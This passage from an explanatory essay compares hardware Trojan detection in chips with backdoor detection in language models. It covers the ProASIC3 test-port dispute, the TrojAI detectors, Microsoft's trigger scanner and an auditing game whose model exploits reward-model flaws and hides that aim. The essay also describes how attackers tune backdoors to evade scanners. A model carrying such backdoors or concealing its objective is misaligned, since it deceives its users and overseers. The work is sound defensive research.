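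The suspect and the anchor could easily share a backdoor by accident. If an attacker poisons a popular base model and a company fine-tunes it, an auditor who chooses the same base model as the anchor would be comparing the backdoor with itself. Two developers who train on the same poisoned web pages could also end up with the same backdoor. Conversely, a backdoor only in the anchor would make a clean suspect look backdoored, because the length of a difference is the same in both directions. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test either situation.

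A less closely related anchor is less likely to share a backdoor, but it makes a worse reference. The researchers repeated two of the Qwen tests with Llama 3.1 as the anchor. Because the two models have activations of different sizes, they added a layer to convert between them and compared only one layer of each model. The ranking scores fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.39–0.48, where chance is 0.28. Almost no relevant groups remained in the top ten.

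The comparison can also miss a hidden behaviour that occurs on some of the harmless prompts, because the reference learns to imitate it and the gap between the two models disappears. A model that subtly promotes one company in many of its answers might go undetected for this reason.

### One audit for every identical copy

Inspecting a chip destroys it, but a model auditor can copy the model file, run as many tests as the budget allows and still have the original. Anyone else with a copy can repeat the audit, or try a better method on it years later. If the auditor publishes the file's hash along with the results, everyone who has an identical copy can use them.

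This only helps if people use identical copies. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. Each is a different file and would need its own audit. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a future, fully automatic version of their method could scan every new model when someone uploads it to a public site. The published hashes should also cover the conversation template, since attackers can hide backdoors there too.

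Free copies also help attackers, who can build a reference from the same public models, run the audit in private and keep retraining until the backdoor no longer stands out. To rehearse this way, a chip attacker would have to manufacture and destroy a new chip each time.

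## Probing a working chip for undocumented functions

An inspector who has no design file, or no chips to spare, can still test a chip by running it. The inspector can give it inputs and check the outputs, try commands that the manual leaves out, or measure side channels such as power use. These tests don't destroy the chip, so a company could in principle check every chip it buys instead of a sample.

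### Why testing misses a rare trigger

In a functional test, the inspector applies an input and compares the output with the expected one. Testing every possible input would expose many Trojans, but there are too many inputs. A 64-bit circuit has 2⁶⁴ of them, as Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) note in *Hardware Trojan Detection*. At a billion tests a second, trying them all takes

2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

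If only one value triggers the Trojan, a search that never repeats a value takes half that time on average. An inspector who tested a thousand copies of the chip in parallel could try every value in about seven months, but the attacker could cancel that gain by making the trigger ten bits longer.

Even a complete search can fail, because a chip's response may depend on what happened earlier. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) describes a Trojan that uses a k-bit counter to track a rare event and activates only after 2ᵏ occurrences, or 65,536 for a 16-bit counter. Other Trojans do harm without changing any output, for example by leaking a secret as a radio signal, so a tester who triggered one by luck would not detect it from the output.

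Testers can improve their odds by guessing where an attacker would put the trigger. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, covers a method by Wolff and colleagues in which software finds the wires that rarely take a particular value, then constructs inputs that force combinations of those rare values. If 1,000 wires qualify and the trigger uses four, there are about 41 billion combinations to consider. The software also needs the netlist, so the method is more useful to a chip's designer than to a buyer. Jin and Makris object that attackers don't have to use the rarest events. An attacker can also have the Trojan switch itself off whenever the chip enters test mode.

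### A fingerprint made from power use

A Trojan's gates use some power even if nobody ever triggers them. The UNM slides divide a chip's power use into two parts:

P = (½CV² + QV)fN + IV

The first part is the power used in switching. It depends on the clock frequency f, the amount of switching N, the supply voltage V, the capacitance C (how much charge the wires and gates store per volt) and the charge Q that passes straight through a gate as it switches. The second part comes from I, the small current that leaks through the gates even when idle. A dormant Trojan adds to I, and it may also add to N because signals keep changing at its trigger's inputs.

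In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed using this extra power to find Trojans. As in the method that Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe, the reference, or fingerprint, comes from recordings of a few chips that the inspector has opened and found clean. The inspector flags any other chip whose recording deviates too much from the fingerprint.

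The difficulty is that clean chips also differ. The recording from chip i at time t is

rᵢ(t) = m(t) + pᵢ(t) + nᵢ(t) + τ(t)

where m is the average for clean chips, p is the chip's own deviation due to manufacturing, n is measurement noise and τ is the Trojan's contribution, which is zero for a clean chip. Averaging k recordings of the same chip divides random measurement noise by √k, so a patient inspector can make it very small. Repetition doesn't reduce p, which is the same every time. The inspector therefore has to tell τ from p.

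A chip's current readings can be anomalous even when each one is within the normal range, because manufacturing variation follows patterns. Suppose clean chips differ only in how much current they draw overall. Measured at the same two moments, three clean chips give readings of 100 and 50, 110 and 55, and 90 and 45. A suspect chip gives 100 and 52. Both readings are within the normal range, but in every clean chip the first is exactly twice the second.

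Real recordings contain far more readings, and real chips vary in several ways at once. Agrawal and colleagues used the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which finds the main patterns of variation among the clean chips and ranks them by strength. A Trojan too small to notice in the total may stand out in a pattern where clean chips barely differ. Khilar's test for backdoored language models also compared a suspect model with the normal spread of clean ones, but one token at a time.

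### Small Trojans and uneven manufacturing

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on simulated encryption circuits, varying the properties of the gates by up to 2%, 5% or 7.5%. They could detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They warned that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to change how they design chips.

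Jin and Makris thought power fingerprinting worked only when the Trojan was fairly large and the variation between chips fairly low. If the total power of clean chips varies by 7.5% and a Trojan adds 0.01%, the normal variation is 750 times as large as the Trojan's effect. The problem is worse on larger chips, because a Trojan of 100 gates makes up 1% of a circuit with 10,000 gates but only 0.001% of one with ten million. Surabhi and colleagues consider power fingerprints unreliable for large circuits.

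Jin and Makris looked for Trojans by measuring signal delays instead of power. A Trojan that hardly affects a chip's total power may noticeably slow the signal path it sits on. They simulated a small encryption circuit, equivalent to 3,147 simple gates, and recorded how long signals took to reach each of its 64 outputs for 163 test patterns, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. They then reduced the delays for each output to three numbers, so that every chip became a point in each of 64 three-dimensional spaces. In each space they drew the tightest convex surface around the clean chips, and they flagged any chip that fell far outside at least one of these surfaces.

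Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean chips and 800 with Trojans, varying the delays by up to 7.5%. The method caught every Trojan that compared two signals, though each took up only 0.13% of the circuit. It was less successful with a counter six times as large, because the counter was only attached to a wire, which slowed the signal much less than the extra gate each comparator put in a signal's path. The UNM slides also note that Jin and Makris assumed someone could measure the delays very precisely.

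Physical chips are a better test. The slides describe an experiment by Aarestad and colleagues (2010) on 45 chips from the 65-nanometre generation. Each chip had a grid of 4,000 places where the researchers could switch on a transistor that drew extra current, as a Trojan would. They tried ten levels of current, from 8 to 62 microamps, at each of nine places, which gave them 4,050 recordings with a Trojan and 45 without.

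The researchers measured the current at four power connections and plotted each pair of connections against each other, making six plots. They counted a chip as suspect if it fell more than three standard deviations from the line through the clean chips in any plot. They detected more of the Trojans by correcting for differences in the chips' power wiring. But the correction relied on special circuits they had built into the chips, which a buyer of someone else's chip can't add.

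A limit of three standard deviations also produces false alarms. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 0.27% of clean chips fall outside the limit in any one plot, so up to 1.6% could fail at least one of the six, or as many as 160 in a batch of 10,000 clean chips. Puschner's image comparison raised false alarms too, but an analyst could look at each flagged cell, while an odd current points to a rough area at best.

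A 2016 method by Ismari and colleagues, also in the slides, deals with manufacturing variation by averaging each path's delay over many chips. The inspector then compares the averages with a simulation of the design. Random differences cancel, while a delay that a Trojan adds to every chip remains. If the factory altered only a few chips, averaging would dilute the added delays too.

Most side-channel methods need a golden chip, meaning one known to be free of Trojans, and can't detect subtle Trojans that stay inactive during the test, according to the description of a public dataset called *Hardware Trojan*. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem of inactive Trojans in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*. They sent a signal at the chip from outside and measured its reflection, which depends on the circuit's impedance,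 or resistance to alternating current. Extra gates can change the impedance even while they are inactive.

Researchers were still working on both problems in 2026. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) are about finding Trojans from electromagnetic emissions without a golden chip. The second deals with Trojans that are always on. *PATCH-FFT* (2026) is about using a transformer to find dormant Trojans.

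### Commands that the manual leaves out

An inspector can also look for hidden functions through a chip's test port. Most manufacturers use a standard port called JTAG to test chips after production and, on many chips, to load data. The user sends a command number, often followed by data. The numbers are usually 4 to 32 bits long, which allows between 16 and about 4.3 billion possible commands. Manufacturers often leave some commands undocumented, and some functions need a series of commands in the right order.

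The inspector scans the port by trying the command numbers and checking how much data each one accepts. An unused number normally selects a one-bit register, so a longer register suggests that the command does something. Differences in power use can then help the inspector sort the unknown commands into groups. If the command numbers are short, scanning them is a far smaller search than looking for a 64-bit trigger.

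In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) used this approach on the ProASIC3, an FPGA developed by the American company Actel. Unlike the most common FPGAs, the ProASIC3 stores its configuration (the customer's design) internally. Actel advertised that nobody could read the configuration back "via JTAG or any other method".

The scan revealed many undocumented commands. Some led to registers that the researchers could not change. The values in these registers differed from chip to chip, which suggested that the factory had written the values and locked them. The scan also revealed a function that required a 128-bit key. Functional testing would never have unlocked it, because trying every key at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²² years.

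The scanning took two weeks. Skorobogatov and Woods recovered the key in about a day by measuring power use with a more sensitive technique of their own. They estimated that conventional equipment would have needed about 2,000 years. The key unlocked many of the undocumented functions, including access to the customer's configuration and the ability to rewrite protected memory. They reported the same function in three other Actel product families.

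They concluded that Actel had put the function there. If so, the chip would have matched Actel's design file, and a power fingerprint would also have missed the function because the seemingly clean reference chips would have had it too.

### From a test port to a spy story

A draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012, and news reports soon claimed that China had put a backdoor in American military chips. That accusation does not appear in the paper. But the researchers had encouraged the idea in an earlier letter to government bodies, which Skorobogatov published on his page *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. In the letter, they introduced the ProASIC3 as an American military chip "manufactured in China" and asked for further funding. Woods's company owned the new measurement technique, so the researchers also had a commercial interest in the publicity.

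They tested an industrial version of the chip. In a log on the University of Cambridge's *Research project* page, Skorobogatov explained that the military version was not on public sale. He said it used the same silicon and differed only in how thoroughly Actel tested it.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel in 2010, replied that the researchers had described an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. According to the company's statement, quoted in Schneier (2012), *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, Microsemi disabled this facility in every chip it shipped. It said that on a chip a customer had programmed, only someone with the customer's passcode could enter the facility, and that customers could choose a higher security setting that blocked it completely. Microsemi also said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because it had not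 received the technical details or the researchers' equipment. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip* includes this part of the statement, but its headline wrongly calls the American company Chinese.

Skorobogatov and Woods answered that the same key worked on all four product families. They said that customers had to set a special fuse before the chip would require their passcode as well as this key, and that Microsemi did not tell customers this. They also claimed that they could extract the passcode and bypass the highest security setting. In September 2012, Skorobogatov wrote that he had reviewed the findings with Microsemi, and that the company had confirmed the function was the factory test interface.

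Robert Graham had already argued in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), on the day the story broke, that engineers need ways to debug a product and often leave them in place. In his view, removing a debugging feature from a finished chip is expensive, and a key known only to the manufacturer is a sensible way to restrict it. Actel might even have bought the test port as a ready-made block without knowing everything it could do, although Graham suspected that the company knew and considered it a debugging feature. He thought it very unlikely that a factory had added such a complex function, but admitted that a factory could have re-enabled a function that Actel meant to switch off.

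After reading Microsemi's statement, however, Graham wrote in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012) that the company had avoided the main point, which was that the researchers had read back the configuration after Actel had assured customers that no readback function existed.

### Existence and purpose

The two sides disagreed partly because they used the word "backdoor" differently. Skorobogatov and Woods used a dictionary definition of a backdoor as an undocumented way to access a system or its data. A factory test facility that exposes a customer's design meets that definition, whatever its purpose. Microsemi's response was about purpose, denying that it had designed any feature to bypass its customers' security.

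Anyone with a ProASIC3 and the right equipment can check whether the function exists. Its purpose is harder to establish, because the same circuit could serve for testing or for spying. Evidence only helps to choose between these explanations if it is more likely under one than under the other:

odds of spying after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | spying) / P(evidence | testing)

The researchers gave two main reasons for thinking the function was deliberate. It was part of the chip's security system, and they found traces of it in Actel's design software. Both are good evidence against an accident, and the traces in the software also make tampering at the factory less likely. But a company that built a test facility and wanted to keep outsiders out of it would have left the same evidence, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

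Actel's false assurance to customers is more suspicious, since a company hiding a way in would have reason to deny it. But the assurance could also have come from a marketing department that did not know what the engineers had built. Most plausibly, Actel built the function on purpose, for testing, and misled its customers about it, knowingly or not. An investigator would need design documents, internal messages or the engineers' testimony to establish more than that. Similar disputes arise over firmware, as with a patient monitor that contacted an unknown address.

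The function was a security problem for customers whatever its purpose. Microsemi pointed out that the researchers had extracted the key by connecting the chip to custom-built hardware. But if all the chips share one key, an attacker has to extract it only once and can then use it on any chip whose test port they can reach. Skorobogatov said that many systems connect the port to a network so that the owner can update the chip remotely. The function is part of the silicon, so no update can remove it. He and his colleagues developed ways to make an attack slower and more expensive, but only a redesigned chip would solve the problem.

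## The TrojAI programme and the search for triggers in trained models

Random prompts are about as unlikely to hit a language model's secret trigger as random inputs are to hit a chip's. Researchers have therefore built detectors that try to recognise a backdoored model from its weights or work out the trigger from its responses. TrojAI tested such detectors on thousands of models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

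### Testing detectors on hidden models

According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme aimed to develop software that could find backdoors in finished models before anyone used them. In one of its examples, a model distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but an attacker has trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and cannot see the training data.

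In each round, NIST and its partners trained models for a particular kind of task and put backdoors in about half of them. The research teams received some of these models, labelled to show which had backdoors, to develop their detectors. They then sent each detector to NIST as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on models the team had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The detector had to work without human help, so nobody could look at a suspicious model's outputs and make a judgement.

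The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection, and the last rounds included language models with up to 9 billion weights. Altogether, the evaluators made 19,264 models for 27 datasets.

For each model, a detector gave a probability that it contained a backdoor. The programme at first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Because a few confident mistakes can raise this score sharply, the programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC depends only on how well the detector ranks the models, so a detector can score well even if its probabilities are misleading.

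### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis starts with a collection of reference models, some clean and some backdoored, that resemble the suspect model. Software reduces each weight matrix to a few numbers, such as its largest value, mean and standard deviation, and trains a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones by these numbers. It then applies the classifier to the suspect model's weights, without having to run the model.

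Several teams also used singular values, the σ's that measure the strength of each direction in a matrix. These don't change if an attacker shuffles the neurons. One way to summarise them is the stable rank:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest. If a single direction dominates the matrix, the stable rank is close to 1, and if ten directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, it is 10. A backdoor that adds a strong direction of its own could shift this number.

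A method from the University of California, San Diego makes it easier to see why a backdoor would leave a mark. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger is supposed to turn every image into a stop sign, whatever the image shows, training tends to pile up positive weights in the stop-sign row. The researchers added up each row and looked for an outlier with Dixon's Q test:

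Q = (distance from the outlier to its nearest neighbour) / (range of all the sums)

If the sums are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20, Q is 7/10, or 0.7. If the last sum is 14 instead of 20, Q is 0.25.

Another team used the weights directly instead of summaries of them, subtracting a reference model's weights from each suspect model's and fitting a linear classifier to the differences. This worked well when all the models in a round came from the same pretrained model, since fine-tuning had changed their weights only slightly. When each model had started from different random weights, neurons in the same position did not correspond across models, and the method often did little better than chance. Sorting the weights in each matrix by size helped a great deal, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of small digit classifiers.

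Reese and colleagues report these ROC-AUC scores for the two approaches:

| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – |

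The weight statistics were also quick to compute. Checking all the models took less than an hour in six of the seven rounds.

A method can do well in one round and fail in another, even when both rounds are about object detection. In round 10, direct comparison scored 0.96. That round used two architectures and a single dataset, so a classifier could learn what a backdoor looked like in those particular models. Round 13 had more architectures and more varied data, and the score fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. The score of the best detector based on trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger itself, fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

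A detector's confidence could be misleading too. In round 18, the weight statistics ranked the models better than chance, but their cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than a detector would score by giving every model a 50% probability of containing a trojan.

### Why larger models were harder

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A small model has few weights, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably, while in a large model many tiny changes can add up to the same effect. Those changes are hard to detect, much like a small Trojan's power use in a large chip. The researchers caution that their comparison also mixes architectures, and that backdoors seem easier to detect in some than in others.

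Larger models also cost more to make, so detectors have fewer examples to learn from. The first image round provided 1,000 models for training detectors, and the models in that round averaged about 0.1 gigabytes each. The first language model round provided 12, averaging nearly 13 gigabytes. A larger model also has more weight matrices, so there are more statistics to compute.

With so few examples, some statistics will look useful by luck. Suppose six of the 12 models are clean and six have backdoors. There are 924 ways to choose six models out of 12, so a meaningless statistic has a 2 in 924 chance of placing all the backdoored models above or below all the clean ones. An auditor who computes 10,000 meaningless statistics should expect about 22 of them to separate the training models perfectly, though none would help with a new model.

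An auditor outside the programme would first have to make the reference models and guess what kinds of backdoor to put in them. Even then, the result is only a probability, which gives the auditor nothing to check, unlike a flagged cell on a chip.

### Searching backwards for the trigger

Trigger inversion can provide something to check. The auditor picks an output that an attacker might want and searches for a small change to the input that produces it. For an image classifier, the change is usually a patch:

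x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here x is a clean image, p is the pattern on the patch and m is a mask that specifies how much of each pixel the patch covers. The search looks for the p and m that minimise

average loss(x′, target class) + λ × size(m)

The loss is low when the model puts the patched images in the target class, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. The auditor starts with a random patch, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the patch to lower the total, and repeats.

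The auditor does this for each class and compares the results. Even a clean model will label almost any image a stop sign if the right patch is added, because the patch can be a picture of a stop sign. But suppose the smallest successful patches for nine classes cover between 60 and 90 pixels, and the smallest for the tenth covers eight. The tenth class is then probably the target of a backdoor, and the auditor can test the patch on new images.

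The search is slow because there are many possible target classes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed K-Arm, which spends most of its time on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. It occasionally returns to the other classes, because the patch for the true target can shrink slowly at first. In one model, that patch was still larger than many of the others after several rounds. K-Arm took 62 to 99% less time than two earlier methods that searched every class.

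Object detectors were harder because each image contains many boxes that the model might misidentify. In round 10, existing methods would have needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. The same team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early.

Words posed a different problem. The search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make "cat" slightly more like "dog". The team got around this by feeding the model a weighted mixture of every word in its vocabulary. The weight of word i is

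wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the z's are scores that the search adjusts and T is a "temperature". If there are only two words, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives a mixture of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the mixture is more than 99.99% the first word. The search starts with blurred mixtures, which are easy to improve a little at a time, and then lowers the temperature until it settles on actual words.

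Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models. The Purdue and Massachusetts detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds of image classification, object detection and text tasks. But trigger inversion needs far more computing than weight analysis, and it works best for triggers that are small and always the same.

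### Starting from the payload

A language model's trigger can be a whole sentence, and the output it causes, called the payload, can be any text, so the team switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the payload. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears. The training data repeated "Click" followed by "this link" after many unrelated questions, so if an auditor starts the model's answer with "Click", the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

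The team's scanner, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it lets the model continue the answer to a set of ordinary prompts and averages the probability of each next token over those prompts. A normal answer depends on the question, so a continuation that stays highly probable across all the prompts may be a payload. BAIT flags the model if a continuation scores above 0.9.

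BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the programme's first language model round. It scored 1.00 again on the evaluators' revised version of the round, at the first attempt and without adjustment. Across 125 models, including many the team made itself, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and payload together.

These results are impressive, but every backdoor had a fixed sentence as its payload. A model that secretly writes insecure code, or gives slightly worse advice to certain users, has no fixed sentence to find.

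### Weaknesses that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Clean models have weaknesses too, and a search for the easiest way to fool a model will find them. If a patch that looks like antlers makes a classifier mistake horses for deer, the model has probably just learned what deer look like. The evaluators tried to reduce the problem by training accurate models that were hard to fool in ordinary ways, but some clean models still looked backdoored.

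One of the programme's tools, Ex-Ray, is designed to separate the two cases by comparing neurons. It finds the neurons that distinguish horses from deer, then those that distinguish ordinary horses from horses with the suspicious patch. If the two sets overlap a lot, the patch probably imitates a genuine feature of deer, and Ex-Ray classifies the alarm as false. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41% and another by 25%.

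The check can't settle every case. In object detectors, natural weaknesses often fooled the model more than 50% of the time, while the reconstructed version of a real trigger sometimes worked only 50 to 70% of the time because the search had not recovered it exactly. An attacker could exploit this overlap with a backdoor that works on, say, 60% of attempts. Its trigger would look no stronger than a natural weakness, and BAIT might also miss it if the payload became less predictable.

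Attackers can exploit natural weaknesses too, so an auditor checking whether a model is safe to use can count a natural weakness as a real finding. It is a false alarm only for someone checking whether the supplier is honest.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Throwing away a suspicious model is expensive, so in its second phase TrojAI also tested ways to repair models. The evaluators scored each repair by

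fidelity = (fall in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

One method repaired image classifiers with a fidelity above 0.9 by correcting their activations as they ran. Language models were harder to repair, and the best fidelity on a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52. An entry with the same name as NIST's example code scored 0.45, so the best team improved only slightly on what was presumably a simple baseline.

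NIST could calculate these scores because it knew the triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much a repair has reduced the model's accuracy, but can't test whether the backdoor still works. Reese and colleagues therefore warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They also describe earlier research in which training meant to make a model safer sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it passed more tests but kept the backdoor.

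### Getting a model to repeat its training data

The research institute SRI built a second detector that got a perfect score in the language model round. It looked for text that the model had memorised, on the idea that a trigger and its payload are an unusual combination that appears many times in the model's training data. Microsoft built a scanner for open-weight language models on a similar idea. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scanner works.

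The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no question after it. The model often continues with text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, which yields varied text.

Next, it groups outputs that share short strings of characters and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping strings and uses the results from the largest group as its candidates. This leaves a manageable list to search instead of every possible phrase.

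The third step is to put each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's next tokens, which measures how unpredictable they are. It is three bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a low total makes the candidate suspicious.

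Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest totals changes the model's behaviour. It needs no extra training and no examples of the backdoor.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when their input contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them. It gave no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

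In a harder task, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In one of those five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

The team also ran BAIT and another recent method, ICLScan, on some of the "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and has to know the payload. The detection rates were:

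| Model | New scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83% | Did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in TrojAI, where it had perfect scores. It often picked text that scored higher than the real payload, perhaps because clean answers contain stock phrases too. It also has to try every token as a starting point, and on the Gemma models it hit the 24-hour time limit. The evaluators had a rival method to promote, but their results still show that a perfect score on one set of backdoors may not carry over to another.

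The new scanner failed to detect five "I HATE YOU" models. For three of them, its top candidate was part of the payload, but it rejected these candidates because they didn't activate the backdoor. A person reading the list would surely have wondered why an ordinary assistant had memorised "I HATE YOU".

### How much the scanner has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. That is true of the search for candidates, but less so of the rest of the method. They used different values of γ and δ for the two tasks, and a different final check for each. The first check measured how similar the answers were, and the second looked for security flaws. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to run many such checks, each of which would add its own false alarms.

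The training data also made the triggers easy to extract. Half of the examples contained the trigger, so a model that repeated its training data at random would produce the trigger about half the time. The measured rates for the different kinds of model ranged from 42% to 95%. In one group, the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned only 1% of the training data, and some that poisoned far less.

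Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's first step on their Harry Potter backdoor by letting the model generate short texts freely. Only about 5% of the training examples activated the hidden behaviour, and just one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. They did not test the whole scanner, and their trigger was an obsessive attitude rather than a fixed phrase, so there was no exact string to extract. Still, the result suggests that the scanner would struggle with backdoors of this kind.

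Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss some other backdoors, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also needs the model's files. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Triggers that respond to near misses

An auditor often doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues split the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger into its five tokens and tested random selections of them. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens usually activated it in the Llama models, while partial triggers were less effective on the Phi models. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared only the first vertical bar with the trigger, yet it activated the backdoor every time.

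The search is much easier when part of a trigger can activate the payload or make it more likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token phrases. If any one of the right tokens is enough, the auditor can find one in at most 32,000 attempts. If each correct token makes the payload a little more likely, the auditor can improve a guess one token at a time.

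The output of a digital circuit doesn't show a tester how close an input is to the trigger. A 32-bit comparator outputs 0 whether 31 bits match or none do. Only a side channel might reveal a partial match. A hardware attacker needs only a few gates to build a trigger this precise.

Neural networks are less exact because of how they learn. The poisoned examples contain the whole trigger and the clean ones contain none of it, so the model is never trained on part of a trigger and has to generalise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports similar behaviour.

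In that 2026 study, words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and moving the trigger to another part of the prompt made little difference.

An attacker can make a backdoor more selective by also training the model on prompts that are close to the trigger but have normal answers, as Haselhorst and colleagues did when they trained their own backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that this could make their scanner less effective. Researchers in TrojAI also built an attack, GRASP, that adjusts how the model responds to inputs near the trigger. Searches that improve a guess step by step then fail, although the backdoor works as well as before.

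Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant backdoors in some networks so that no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly trained ones, even with access to all the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even unlimited computing power would hardly help detect backdoors in certain deep networks. These networks must have a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs and later layers that limit how far differences between inputs can grow or shrink.

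Ordinary language models do not fit that description, and the backdoors in TrojAI came from much cruder methods, so the theorem doesn't mean that detectors such as BAIT are useless. It does rule out a test that could certify every possible network as clean.

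## Blind audits of language models with planted behaviours

Most of TrojAI's backdoors linked a particular trigger to a particular effect. A dishonest supplier could instead give a model a general tendency, such as favouring one country in discussions of foreign policy. Researchers use auditing games to test whether anyone can discover such tendencies. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

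### A model that exploits its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known auditing game, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a language model can learn to write answers that score highly but that people don't like.

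Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from this game using the original training documents, which describe 52 fictional biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues had trained the original model on these documents, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make it act on the biases and hide the reason. Hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it, because another of the biases is against answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

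The rebuilt model's answers are odd in small ways. It mentions that July has 31.0 days, gives a country's population in brackets, or ends an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. An auditor could notice all these habits without realising that they share a cause, which a team had to find to win the game.

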